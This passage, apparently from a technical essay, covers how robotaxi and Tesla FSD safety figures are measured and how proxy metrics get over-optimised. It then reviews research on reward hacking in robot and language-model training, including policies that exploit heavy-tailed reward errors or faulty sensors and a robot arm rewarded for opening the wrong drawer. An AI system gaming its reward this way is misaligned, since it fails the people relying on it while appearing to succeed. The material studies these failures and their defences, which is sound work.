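| Crashes with a serious injury or death, all areas | 0.01 | 0.21 |
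| Crashes with any injury, Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death, Austin | 0.00 | 0.17 |

Overall, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. Its count includes crashes regardless of fault.

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA. The benchmark comes from police records and mileage for ordinary passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. This correction is a national estimate and may be wrong for a particular city, but without it the reduction would still be about 74%.

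Waymo chose the method and calculated the figures, but it publishes the underlying data so that others can repeat the analysis. Quartz (2026) reports that the research passed peer review and that analysts note the cars use only pre-mapped urban roads. The figures are good evidence that Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on similar streets.

Waymo's injury-crash statistics contain very little information about how its cars behave around school buses, because none of the violations caused a collision and so none is counted. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California, and the company reported minor injuries to NHTSA (2026). That collision meets Waymo's definition of an injury crash, but no school bus seems to have been involved.

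Even a very dangerous behaviour could barely change the overall injury-crash rate. In Austin, Waymo's rate implies about 11 injury crashes by the end of June 2026, compared with 68 at the human benchmark rate. If one in every 100 school bus violations injured a child, an invented and alarmingly high figure, the 24 known violations would have added about a quarter of one crash to Waymo's 11.

The total also combines many versions of the software. Koopman argues that if the violations were new in autumn 2025, the earlier safe miles were driven on different software and did not reveal the problem. If the violations were old, Waymo had either missed them or not fixed them. The published record suggests that both are partly true, because violations occurred before the August release, which then introduced a new fault.

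It is less clear whether Waymo's cars are worse than people around school buses. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said in January that the company was confident its cars were better. Koopman roughly estimated that they broke the law at school buses perhaps ten times as often as human drivers. Neither statement came with enough data to check it.

The district's cameras catch a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all vehicles, or about 194 a week over a 36-week school year. Waymo's 1.5 a week was therefore about 0.8% of the total. How Waymo compares with other drivers depends on its share of the traffic that met stopped buses. Its cars were as bad as the average driver if that share was 0.8%, and ten times worse if it was 0.08%. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus, and the answer would supply much of the information needed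 to work out the share.

### The dispute over suspending service

In its letter of 20 November, the district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it had made deeper software changes and could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. The letter did not limit this demand to areas around schools, although *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026) describes it as a request to halt operations there.

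Waymo refused the district's request. The district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, told WSMV that the company "did not agree with our risk assessment" (*Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say*, 2025). When Waymo announced the recall, it said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). The district repeated its request in January, after further violations.

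Waymo's crash figures give it a serious argument against suspending service during the disputed hours. In Austin, they imply about 2.7 fewer injury crashes for every million miles that its cars drive in place of people. If its cars covered 100,000 miles a week during those hours, and human drivers would drive all of those miles instead, suspension would lead to about 0.27 extra injury crashes a week. At 1.5 violations a week, suspension would prevent more injuries than it caused only if more than about 18% of violations injured somebody.

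But a crash that hits a child at a bus stop may do much more harm than a typical injury crash. If one such injury counted as 20 times as bad, the threshold would fall to about 1%. The calculation also assumes that Waymo's advantage during school hours matches its all-day average, and the published figures don't show whether it does.

Waymo also had options short of suspending service across the city. Koopman suggested putting safety drivers in the cars, or keeping the cars away from school buses by using the online apps that track them. Either could have preserved most of the safety benefit while engineers worked on the software. Returning to the software from before August would have removed the fault described in the recall, but not whatever caused the earlier violations.

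Koopman's wider criticism is that Waymo alone decided whether to keep driving. He wrote that two of Waymo's fixes seemed to have failed, so outsiders had little reason to trust another assurance. The recall report describes only one remedy, the November update, but Waymo had already told Insurance Journal (2025) in October that it had made improvements. Koopman also argued that a human driver with dozens of such violations would probably have lost their licence, while Texas had imposed no visible penalty on Waymo. He proposed something like a points system, which would force a company to stop driving in certain conditions after repeated violations. California's regulator used a similar power in November 2026, when it ordered Waymo off the state's freeways after incidents in construction zones, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*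 (2026).

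## Choosing a release from fleet data

A company can over-optimise a release metric just by shipping the version that scores best. That version's score is likely to be too high, either by luck or because the metric misses something the version does badly.

### Twenty candidates, one winner

Suppose a company tests 20 candidates. Their true quality varies with a standard deviation of 1 point, and random error in the tests adds a standard deviation of 2 points. If both follow a bell curve, the measured scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.24$ points. The highest of 20 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the apparent winner leads the average candidate by

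$$1.87 \times 2.24 \approx 4.2 \text{ points}.$$

True quality accounts for only a fifth of the variance in the scores, so on average a fifth of the winner's lead, about 0.8 points, is real.

Shipping the winner is still sensible, since a candidate picked at random would on average be no better than the rest. Announcing a 4.2-point improvement would be a mistake. Testing the winner again on fresh data would give a fair estimate, as long as the company doesn't respond to a disappointing result by retesting the runner-up and then the other candidates until one does well.

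Selecting the highest-scoring candidate can lower true quality when the error in the score isn't random. Suppose the tests are exact but measure passenger comfort, and the candidates differ in skill and in reluctance to brake. These vary independently, with standard deviations of 1 point for skill and 2 for reluctance. The comfort score is skill plus reluctance, but true quality is skill minus half the reluctance. For each point a candidate scores above average, it has on average 0.2 points more skill and 0.8 points more reluctance, so its true quality is on average 0.2 points lower.

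| Winner's average lead | Random test error | Reluctance to brake |
|---|---|---|
| In the first test | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| In a fresh test of the same kind | 0.8 | 4.2 |
| In true quality | 0.8 | −0.8 |

Repeating the test would expose a lucky winner but not a reluctant one, because reluctance raises the score every time. The company would need a different measure, such as missed hazards, to detect reluctance. Building more candidates would make the problem worse. With 100 candidates, the reluctant winner would lead by 5.6 points on comfort but be 1.1 points worse than average.

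### Miles between interventions

Companies often judge driving software by how far it goes between interventions, because interventions are common enough to count. Roth's *The Tracker Shows a Collapse* compares two figures for Tesla's FSD. Volunteers who log their drives on a public website reported a critical disengagement, meaning a takeover for safety, about every 1,950 miles. Tesla reported a major crash every 5.3 million miles. The two groups of drivers differ, but on these figures there are about 2,700 critical disengagements for every major crash. A test too short to measure the crash rate can therefore still produce dozens of interventions.

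Tesla also tracks miles between interventions. In a Reuters investigation that Carrier Management republished, former employees described two large office screens that displayed the figure. One said it went up and down "like the stock market", without consistent improvement. Two said each update improved some driving behaviours and worsened others, changes that a single average would not show.

The company has also used the metric to promote new versions. In its 2024 roadmap, it promised an update with "~3x improved miles between necessary interventions" but did not specify the baseline version, according to Electrek. In October 2024 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, predicted that FSD would soon exceed 10,000 miles between critical interventions, which Fortune (2024) called a bold claim. The volunteers' figure of 1,950 miles dates from June 2026.

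Such figures vary widely when the sample is small. Fortune (2025) reported that in January 2025 Musk praised volunteers' data in which version 13 drove 724 highway miles per critical intervention, up from 85 for version 12.5. Electrek noted that the volunteers had driven only 8,000 miles with version 13 at the time. The highway figure fell to 624 once they had driven nearly twice as far. On all roads, version 13 drove 489 miles per critical intervention, 2.7 times as far as version 12.5, which drove 183. Tesla had promised five to six times as far.

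The shortfall is probably not due to chance. About 16,000 miles at 489 miles per disengagement implies about 33 disengagements, and a count of that size is compatible with a true average of roughly 350 to 700 miles. Even 700 miles is less than four times the old figure.

Version 14.1 later brought a larger jump, to 9,300 city miles per critical disengagement among a small group of early users. The figure then fell to between 1,500 and 2,000 as Tesla released version 14.2 widely. Roth attributes the peak to sparse data, which is plausible. If, for example, the early users had one critical disengagement in 9,300 miles, the 95% interval for the true figure would run from about 1,700 to 370,000 miles.

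Roth also concludes, on weaker evidence, that the software did not get worse between those versions. One of his reasons is that the share of drives without a critical disengagement barely changed. But if a drive averages 15 miles, a fall from 9,300 miles per disengagement to 1,950 would lower that share only from 99.8% to 99.2%, which would look flat on his chart. He also found a slight improvement from version 13 to version 14 among 17 volunteers, but he included only people who had recorded a critical disengagement on both. The data do not settle whether version 14.2 was worse than 14.1.

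The count also depends on how willing drivers are to intervene. In 2026 Tesla added a display of how long the driver has gone without intervening. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v14.3.3 (2026.14.6.6) adds a new FSD intervention-free live streak counter* quotes a well-known tester who warned that the display discourages people from taking over when they should. If he is right, the display would improve the metric without any change in how the software drives.

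### Easy miles

An overall average can even rank two versions in the wrong order. Suppose version A needs an intervention every 100 miles in the city and every 1,000 miles on highways, and version B every 80 and every 800. B is worse on both. If $c$ is the share of miles driven in the city, and $m_c$ and $m_h$ are the miles per intervention in the city and on highways, the overall figure is

$$\frac{1}{c/m_c + (1-c)/m_h}.$$

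| | City | Highway | Share of miles in the city | Overall miles per intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 100 | 1,000 | 50% | 182 |
| Version B | 80 | 800 | 10% | 421 |

B appears more than twice as good as A because its users drove mostly on highways. If they had driven half their miles in the city, as A's users did, B would have averaged 145 miles. Engineers can avoid this mistake by calculating the average for each road type separately, then applying the same mix of road types to both versions. Differences in weather, traffic or time of day can cause the same problem, and engineers can only correct for conditions they record.

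### California abandons disengagement reports

Until 2026, companies that tested self-driving cars in California had to report their disengagements to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) every year. A disengagement occurred when the technology failed or the test driver had to take over for safety. The reports published in February 2026 covered more than 9 million test miles. In the accompanying announcement, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), the DMV warned that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

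The disengagement count mixed very different events. Of 341 disengagements in an early report by Google, 272 were technology failures, a category that included broken wires and odd sensor readings. Drivers initiated the other 69 for safety reasons, according to the campaign group Consumer Watchdog. A company could also improve its figure by testing on easier roads or by telling drivers to wait longer before taking over. Waiting longer would make testing more dangerous.

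New rules abolished the requirement on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights", since they included precautionary and routine takeovers. Companies now report more specific events, which California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes:

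- **Hard braking:** the car loses at least 3 m/s of speed while braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more. Only companies with testing permits report this.
- **System failures:** a test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably.
- **Immobilisations:** a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and can't continue without a person driving or retrieving it.
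- **Mileage:** the total distance driven, which allows the DMV to calculate rates.

Monthly reporting began on 26 August 2026, under the schedule in California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026).

These reports should be more useful, especially since each braking report must give the location and the objects that triggered the braking. But they don't count a car that brakes for shadows on a 25 mph street, or one that brakes slightly more gently than the threshold. Hard braking also becomes rarer if a car no longer responds to real hazards. And if a test driver has to keep a car from running a red light while its system is working as designed, there may be no malfunction to report.

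### Drivers who optimise a score

People can also game a metric that a company applies to them. In 2021 Tesla introduced the Safety Score, which rates an owner's driving from 0 to 100, and used it to decide who could try an early version of FSD. Version 3.0, as Tesla's *Safety Score* sets it out, predicts collisions per million miles. With rounded coefficients, the formula is

$$P = 0.328 \times 1.259^{B} \times 1.008^{T} \times 1.002^{F} \times 1.181^{D} \times 1.030^{N} \times 1.040^{S} \times 1.011^{U},$$

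$$\text{score} = 118.83 - 57.44\,P.$$

$B$ measures hard braking, $T$ aggressive turning, $F$ following too closely, $N$ late-night driving, $S$ speeding and $U$ driving without a seat belt. $D$ is 1 if the car forcibly switches off its driver assistance during a trip and 0 otherwise. A driver with zero on every factor scores 100. Raising $B$ alone from 0 to 1 multiplies predicted collisions by 1.26 and lowers the score to about 95.

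Tesla derived the formula from 26.5 billion miles of fleet data, so hard braking probably predicts collisions. People who brake hard tend to follow too closely or notice hazards late. But a driver who wants a better score can lower $B$ either by leaving more room or by not braking when necessary.

A few owners described dangerous ways to raise their Safety Score. Vice's *Tesla Rolls Out Janky Safety Score for Beta Testing Wannabes* quotes one who said he raised his by "not braking for the cyclist who crossed against the red". He also drove around the block a few times before going home. InsideEVs' *It's Not Just You* reports that some owners avoided certain roads or times of day. In CleanTechnica's *Tesla's Safety Score Algorithm Is Extremely Sensitive*, an owner describes scoring 97 instead of 100 after stopping quickly for a yellow light.

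These are only anecdotes, and some may be jokes. CleanTechnica's *I'd Bet Tesla's "Safety Score" Has Increased Safe Driving Significantly* (2021) argues the opposite, though it also repeats a second-hand story of someone who ran a stop sign to avoid braking. Both sides could be right if most drivers left more room and a few took risks. Crash rates from before and after the score's introduction would be better evidence than either.

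Tesla has since fixed some of the faults. According to its *Previous Safety Score Versions*, it stopped counting braking for a yellow light that the car detects. It also added speeding, which Vice had noticed was missing.

In version 3.0, Tesla also assigns a score of 100 to every mile driven with FSD, regardless of how FSD drove. Someone who scores 80 when driving by hand and uses FSD for half their miles therefore sees a combined score of 90.

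The score also affected Tesla's fleet data, because Tesla admitted high scorers first. Its early FSD miles therefore came from drivers who were unusually careful or at least unusually interested in their scores. Their interventions were a poor guide to what ordinary owners would do.

### How much safer is a supervised Tesla?

In 2025 Tesla's finance chief and the chair of its board said that a car using FSD was ten times safer than a human driver. Reuters found that the company had compared its own crashes in which an airbag deployed with all crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, many of which are too mild to set off an airbag. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, recalculated the figure for Reuters using airbag crashes for both groups, and the advantage fell from ten times to about three.

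Other choices favoured Tesla. Its cars averaged 4.1 years old, while the average American vehicle was 12.8 years old and more likely to lack automatic emergency braking. Tesla counted a crash only if FSD was on or had switched off in the previous five seconds, whereas federal reporting rules use 30 seconds. Until November 2025, its figures also included Autopilot, an older system meant for highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. Removing Autopilot reduced the claim to seven times safer, but Tesla kept the comparison between airbag and towing crashes.

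Tesla made a fairer comparison when it sought approval in Europe. *Article 39*, its evidence for regulators, compares FSD with people driving Teslas that have active safety features, on the same class of road. FSD had 69% fewer major collisions on arterial roads, 50% fewer on smaller urban through roads and 40% fewer on local streets. FSD therefore travelled between 1.7 and 3.2 times as far per major collision.

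Even these figures don't isolate the effect of the software. Tesla acknowledges that it could not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and describes the results as associations, not causal estimates. If drivers switch FSD off before an awkward junction or in heavy rain, those harder miles count as manual driving. The comparison also measures a car with a person supervising it, so it can't show how safe the car would be without supervision.

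On 16 June 2026 the US senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine Tesla's claims. In their letter, published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), they repeat several of Reuters' criticisms and add that a crash may destroy the equipment that reports it, so Tesla's automatic count could miss some of the worst crashes. They also complain that crash rates can't be calculated because NHTSA doesn't require companies to report mileage with their crashes. They asked for answers by 6 July. NHTSA said it was reviewing the letter, and Tesla did not comment, according to Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving’ Safety Data* (2026).

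Tesla told Swedish regulators that FSD could save 32,000 lives, a figure that assumes every vehicle in the United States is replaced by a Tesla using FSD. The Swedish Transport Agency said it would "look behind headline figures", according to Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof*.

### What a clean record can prove

A new version may have no crashes at all in testing, and that proves less than it seems to. If crashes happen independently at a rate of $\lambda$ per mile, the chance of none in $n$ miles is $e^{-\lambda n}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

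$$\lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 100,000 miles without a crash, the 95% upper bound is about 3 crashes per 100,000 miles, or one every 33,000 miles.

Tesla's European evidence includes 793,000 miles of test driving with no collisions that the company attributed to FSD. The upper bound on the rate of such collisions is 3.8 per million miles, close to the human benchmark for injury crashes in the American cities where Waymo operates. Tesla's record is a little more impressive than this comparison suggests, because it also covers minor collisions. However, trained drivers were supervising the cars, and Tesla itself decided which collisions to attribute to FSD.

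Measuring rarer events takes far more driving. To show with 95% confidence that a car has fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a company would need 300 million miles without a fatal crash. It would probably release several new versions along the way, and each substantial change would make the earlier miles less relevant. This difficulty is the main reason to judge releases by interventions or hard braking, despite the faults of those measures.

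### Looking behind the score

One precaution is to keep at least one outcome measure out of both training and selection. Warehouse staff could, for example, open a random sample of parcels and check for damage. If managers began to choose between versions by that damage rate, they would need another independent measure.

Engineers should also count failures by type. Tesla's cars passed more than 99% of over 230,000 staged tests on fixed European routes, with no safety-critical events. They passed 98.9% of 6,974 tests at roundabouts and failed about 77. Whether the cars entered hesitantly or failed to give way in those 77 tests matters more than the average pass rate.

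Someone should also watch the highest-scoring episodes. In one of the drawer experiments, most of them showed the arm opening the wrong drawer. The top of a ranking tends to include the episodes that the proxy overrates most, for the same reason that the winner among 20 candidates has an inflated score. Unlike the check on a reward model before training, this review can uncover an exploit that the starting controller never showed.

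### Replay and shadow mode

Engineers can test a candidate release on recorded drives before it controls a vehicle. They feed it the sensor data and compare its choices with what happened. Replay is cheap and repeatable, and lets engineers test every candidate on the same rare events.

Recorded traffic doesn't react to the candidate release, so replay can make the candidate look more dangerous or safer than it is. Suppose that in a recording the old version edged into a roundabout and an approaching driver slowed down. If the candidate pulls out a second earlier, the recorded car doesn't brake any sooner, so the replay may show a collision that a real driver would have avoided. If the candidate waits, the recorded car still slows for a vehicle that is no longer there, so the candidate may seem to have a comfortable gap that wouldn't have existed in real traffic.

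Shadow mode runs a candidate release on live sensor data while a person or the current version drives. The car ignores the candidate's commands but records where they differ from what the driver did. Engineers can use these records to count events that complaints leave out. They can count a needless braking when the candidate would have braked on a clear road, and a possible missed hazard when the driver braked for an obstacle but the candidate would not have.

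But the candidate is still never tested on the results of its own actions, because the driver keeps the car in the right place. Shadow mode therefore can't reveal a failure to recover from drift, like that of comma.ai's imitation-only controller. Disagreement with the driver also isn't always a mistake, since a candidate that stops fully at every stop sign would differ from drivers who roll through.

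### Fair trials on robots

A robot maker can let each candidate version control a robot, but testing them on different days can skew the comparison, because the light changes, the gripper wears and the operator gets better at resetting the scene. Interleaved trials avoid this by running the versions alternately or in random order, as Luo and colleagues did with the real arm. If the trials are also blind, the people who reset the scene and score the results don't know which version is running, so they can't favour one. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, used blind, randomised trials to compare robot controllers trained on many tasks with ones trained on a single task.

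Comparing robot controllers also takes more trials than many developers expect. If one controller succeeds in 40 of 50 trials and another in 35 of 50, the gap is 10 percentage points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to +27 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 80% and 70%, researchers need about 290 trials of each controller.

Checking the results repeatedly during a test, and stopping when one controller seems clearly ahead, raises the risk of a false result. If researchers check ten times, using the usual 5% threshold each time, they have about a 19% chance of declaring a winner between two identical controllers. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, developed a test that keeps this risk below a chosen limit while allowing early stopping, which saves robot time when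 the difference between controllers is large.

### How Boston Dynamics released a controller for Spot

Spot is a four-legged robot that inspects factories, mines and nuclear sites. Its earlier software generated dozens of possible movement plans at once, scored them and used the best. It fell only once every few hundred hours, but engineers found that changing the scoring to fix one kind of fall could make Spot worse elsewhere. They therefore trained a learned controller to work alongside the existing one. Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* describes how the company prepared it for customers:

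1. Engineers trained the controller in more than a million simulations with varied stairs, friction and rough ground. The reward combined following commands with not falling or bumping into things.
2. They tested it on simulated scenarios of increasing difficulty, for example by lowering the friction to find the slipperiest floor it could cross. It had to improve in certain scenarios without getting worse in hundreds of others where the existing software already did well.
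3. They installed it on an internal fleet of Spots that run day and night, for more than 2,000 hours a week in total, on different floors and stairs and in simulated weather.
4. When a robot fell or got into difficulty, they tried to reproduce the problem in simulation. If they could, they added it to either the training scenarios or the test scenarios, and retrained the controller.
5. After thousands of hours of simulated and real operation, they shipped it to customers in version 4.0 of Spot's software.

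In the second step, the company compared individual scenarios, which addresses the problem of averages. The internal fleet then provides evidence that doesn't depend on the simulator. A reproduced fall should be used for training or testing, but not both, because a controller trained on a scenario will probably pass it.

The internal fleet can catch a serious decline fairly quickly, but detecting small gains depends on the simulated tests. Suppose a robot running the old software falls once every 500 hours, an invented figure in line with "hundreds of hours". At 2,000 hours a week, it would take roughly six weeks of testing each version to distinguish a doubling to 1,000 hours between falls from chance. A 20% improvement would take more than a year of testing for each version.

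Those tests can miss failures where the simulator is wrong. Engineers can add a fall to the scenarios only if they can reproduce it in simulation, and the falls they can't reproduce may be the ones that involve physics the simulator lacks. *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (2025) describes a partial remedy that uses the robot's own sensors to measure the difference between simulated and real movement, then adjusts the simulator's settings to reduce it.

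Boston Dynamics' process for choosing a release is well designed to prevent over-optimisation. The company says that Spot now falls less often, both in the company's own fleet and at customers' sites, but it gives no fall rates from before and after the release, so the public evidence for the improvement is limited.

### Staged release

In a staged release, a company installs a new version on a small part of the fleet and extends it only if nothing goes wrong. This limits the harm from common faults, but rare ones can easily go unnoticed. Suppose a fault causes a crash once every million miles and each car drives 30 miles a day. A thousand cars would cover 210,000 miles in a week, and the chance of even one such crash would be only 19%. If the company then updated 1.5 million cars, about Roth's figure for the fleet that received FSD version 14.2, there would be about 45 crashes a day.

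Drivers who volunteer for early versions, such as comma.ai's nightly users, may not be typical, so the choice of cars also matters. If the company picks cars at random and leaves a similar group on the old version, it can compare the two over the same weeks, in the same weather and traffic. It should also decide in advance what would halt the release, because managers who have already announced a version have an incentive to explain away a bad week.

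None of this helps if the cars don't record the failure. A staged release judged by crashes alone would have missed Waymo's school bus violations, for example.

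## Limits on training and on the running machine

Developers can limit how strongly training optimises a proxy and what the finished controller may do. Each limit rests on an assumption and fails when that assumption is wrong. Most of the evidence on training limits comes from language models and small simulations, so it is more a guide to what could go wrong on robots than a measurement of it.

### Staying near the reference policy

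The most common training limit is a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, like the one behind the exponential reweighting in the drawer experiment. It is meant to keep the learned policy close to the reference policy, because a reward model is most accurate on behaviour like its training data, and the reference policy usually produced behaviour of that kind.

The penalty may be less effective than its popularity suggests. Gao and colleagues found that it made the gold score level off sooner, but the score at any given distance from the reference policy was the same as without a penalty. The penalty therefore acted like stopping training early, although they warned that this might depend on their training settings. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports similar reward hacking at every value of $\beta$ tested, from 0.001 to 0.1.

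A strong penalty can also do harm. In one test in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), raising $\beta$ to 0.3 cut a model's accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty preserves the reference policy's mix of good and bad ways to earn the reward, which helps only if training would have reached a worse mix. Similarly, when the right drawer had the highest of the made-up scores in the drawer task, a moderate penalty kept many wrong-drawer failures that a weaker one would have removed.

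How strong should the penalty be, then? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tie the answer to the amount of human feedback. If $K$ is the KL divergence that training allows and $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the reward model, they prove that the true improvement is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ measures how much true quality varies between responses and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given request. Allowing $K$ to exceed the logarithm can't raise this ceiling, and invites over-optimisation.

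If $p$ is 1%, for example, 10,000 comparisons justify a KL divergence of about 5.3. A million comparisons justify only 9.9 and raise the ceiling by 37%. The rule closely fitted experiments with language models, but it assumes that true quality follows a bell curve. The numbers should be tested before they are applied to a robot.

Developers can also update the reference policy during training. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), weakening the penalty over time worked better than keeping it fixed, and periodically replacing the reference with the current policy worked better still. However, each replacement lets the policy move the same distance again, so its total movement no longer has a fixed limit. Wang and colleagues kept their robots' reference policy frozen, which preserves the limit but also restricts how much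 the robots can improve.

### A cautious start that may have backfired

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a language model that starts out closer to its reference policy does more reward hacking in later training. They trained a model on human preferences at three levels of caution, then trained each version further against a group of reward models while checking its answers to maths problems. Their measure of cumulative reward hacking was 31 for the least cautious version, 43 for the middle one and 146 for the most cautious.

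Sahoo and colleagues argue that caution makes a model's output less varied, but I would not put much weight on this explanation. The three versions began the later training with almost equally varied output, and the proof in the paper's appendix supports the opposite conclusion. The caution setting also determined the strength of the penalty in the later training, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of the starting point. It covered three settings and one family of language models, and it didn't include robots. Still, the result is a reason to test whether a cautious start helps rather than assume it does.

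### When a small change is enough

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, identify a case in which a KL penalty can fail completely. It depends on how often the proxy makes enormous errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\Pr(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0.$$

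Suppose that a faulty sensor occasionally produces a huge reward and that, under the reference policy, the chance of a reward above $x$ is $1/x^2$. A policy could learn to trigger the fault slightly more often. Each row below describes a policy that raises the average proxy reward by about 20.

| Reward exceeds | Frequency before | Frequency after | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.60 |
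| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 0.08 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 0.001 |

The policy in the last row behaves normally 99.99% of the time, so it is hardly any better at its job and incurs almost no penalty. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy tails such a policy always exists, however large the reward and however small the permitted divergence.

If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the penalty can instead, in theory, improve true quality without limit. The two language reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked light-tailed. Independence is less plausible, and they say it seems not to hold in practice. They also note that the bad policies they describe are only one way to score well, so training may never find them.

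A bounded reward, like the capped cube-spinning score that Ma and colleagues used, rules out this failure but doesn't prevent smaller errors. Robometer's scores, for example, are success probabilities and can't exceed 1, yet they still led a robot arm to the wrong drawer.

### Penalising the places a policy visits

A penalty on actions can also let small errors add up when a machine acts many times in a row. A car travelling at 30 metres per second and pointing half a degree off the lane's direction drifts about 26 cm sideways every second. It could be leaving its lane within four seconds, even if each steering command looks nearly normal.

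Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore compare how often two policies visit each situation and take each action there. If $\mu$ is this set of frequencies, they maximise

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}})}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the reference policy, and $\sigma$ is the proxy's standard deviation under that policy. No penalty is needed when the correlation is perfect ($r = 1$).

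The $\chi^2$ divergence increases much more than the KL divergence when a policy makes rare behaviour more common. If the share of visits to some situation rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, the KL divergence is about 0.37 and the $\chi^2$ divergence is about 9.8.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method on Pan and colleagues' traffic and insulin simulations. In traffic, the proxy was again average speed, and unrestrained training again led to a blocked slip road. In the insulin task, they reversed the earlier roles, making cost the proxy and the patient's health the true reward. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, in thousands. Higher is better, so the figures closest to zero are best.

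| Training | Traffic | Glucose control |
|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | −2.28 | −72.6 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 |
| Proxy with a KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −73.4 |
| Proxy with a $\chi^2$ penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −43.4 |

In traffic, the ordinary KL penalty did well. In glucose control, it prevented disaster but didn't improve on the reference policy, because giving slightly less insulin each time eventually took the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. The new penalty achieved about 86% as much improvement as training on the true reward. But a $\chi^2$ penalty on situations but not actions scored −2.18 in traffic, barely better than the reference policy.

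These figures also make the penalty look better than it would in practice, because each row shows the penalty strength that gave the best true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, object that a developer who lacks the true reward can't choose the strength this way. They instead train against the worst case among all true rewards that have a given correlation with the proxy. This improved worst-case results, but someone still has to choose the correlation.

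Liu and colleagues also found that policies from the original method sometimes entered situations the reference policy never visited. The method estimates visit frequencies with a second neural network, which had trained too little to detect this. Training it for longer helped.

### Asking several reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same behaviour. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data from different random starting points. They compared three ways to combine the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. If four models score an attempt at 0.3 and one scores it at 0.9, the average is 0.42 but the lowest is 0.3. Under the lowest-score rule, a policy therefore gains nothing from behaviour that only one model overrates.

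Coste and colleagues mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate human disagreement. Picking the best of many answers by the average score still led to over-optimisation, but the other two rules prevented it. In reinforcement learning, those two rules also needed a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

Averaging an ensemble of reward models can't remove an error they all share. Suppose every model overrates a behaviour by 0.2 and also has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3. Averaging five models reduces the independent error's standard deviation to 0.13, and averaging 100 reduces it to 0.03, but the shared error stays at 0.2. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a general version of this result. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found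 that ensembles worked better when the differences between members began at the earliest stage of training, but even those ensembles didn't eliminate reward hacking because their members made similar mistakes.

Later results are less encouraging than those of Coste and colleagues. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that, in text summarisation tests, a model trained with a disagreement penalty won about 6% of comparisons, against 60% for the paper's own method.

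Robot reward models may be especially prone to shared errors. Robometer and RoboReward are both versions of Qwen3-VL, and training a robot arm with either one made it open the wrong drawer more often, so averaging their scores probably would not have helped. Reward models that use the same camera also all miss anything that camera doesn't capture.

### Stopping early

Another option is to stop training before the true result declines. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule for when to stop.

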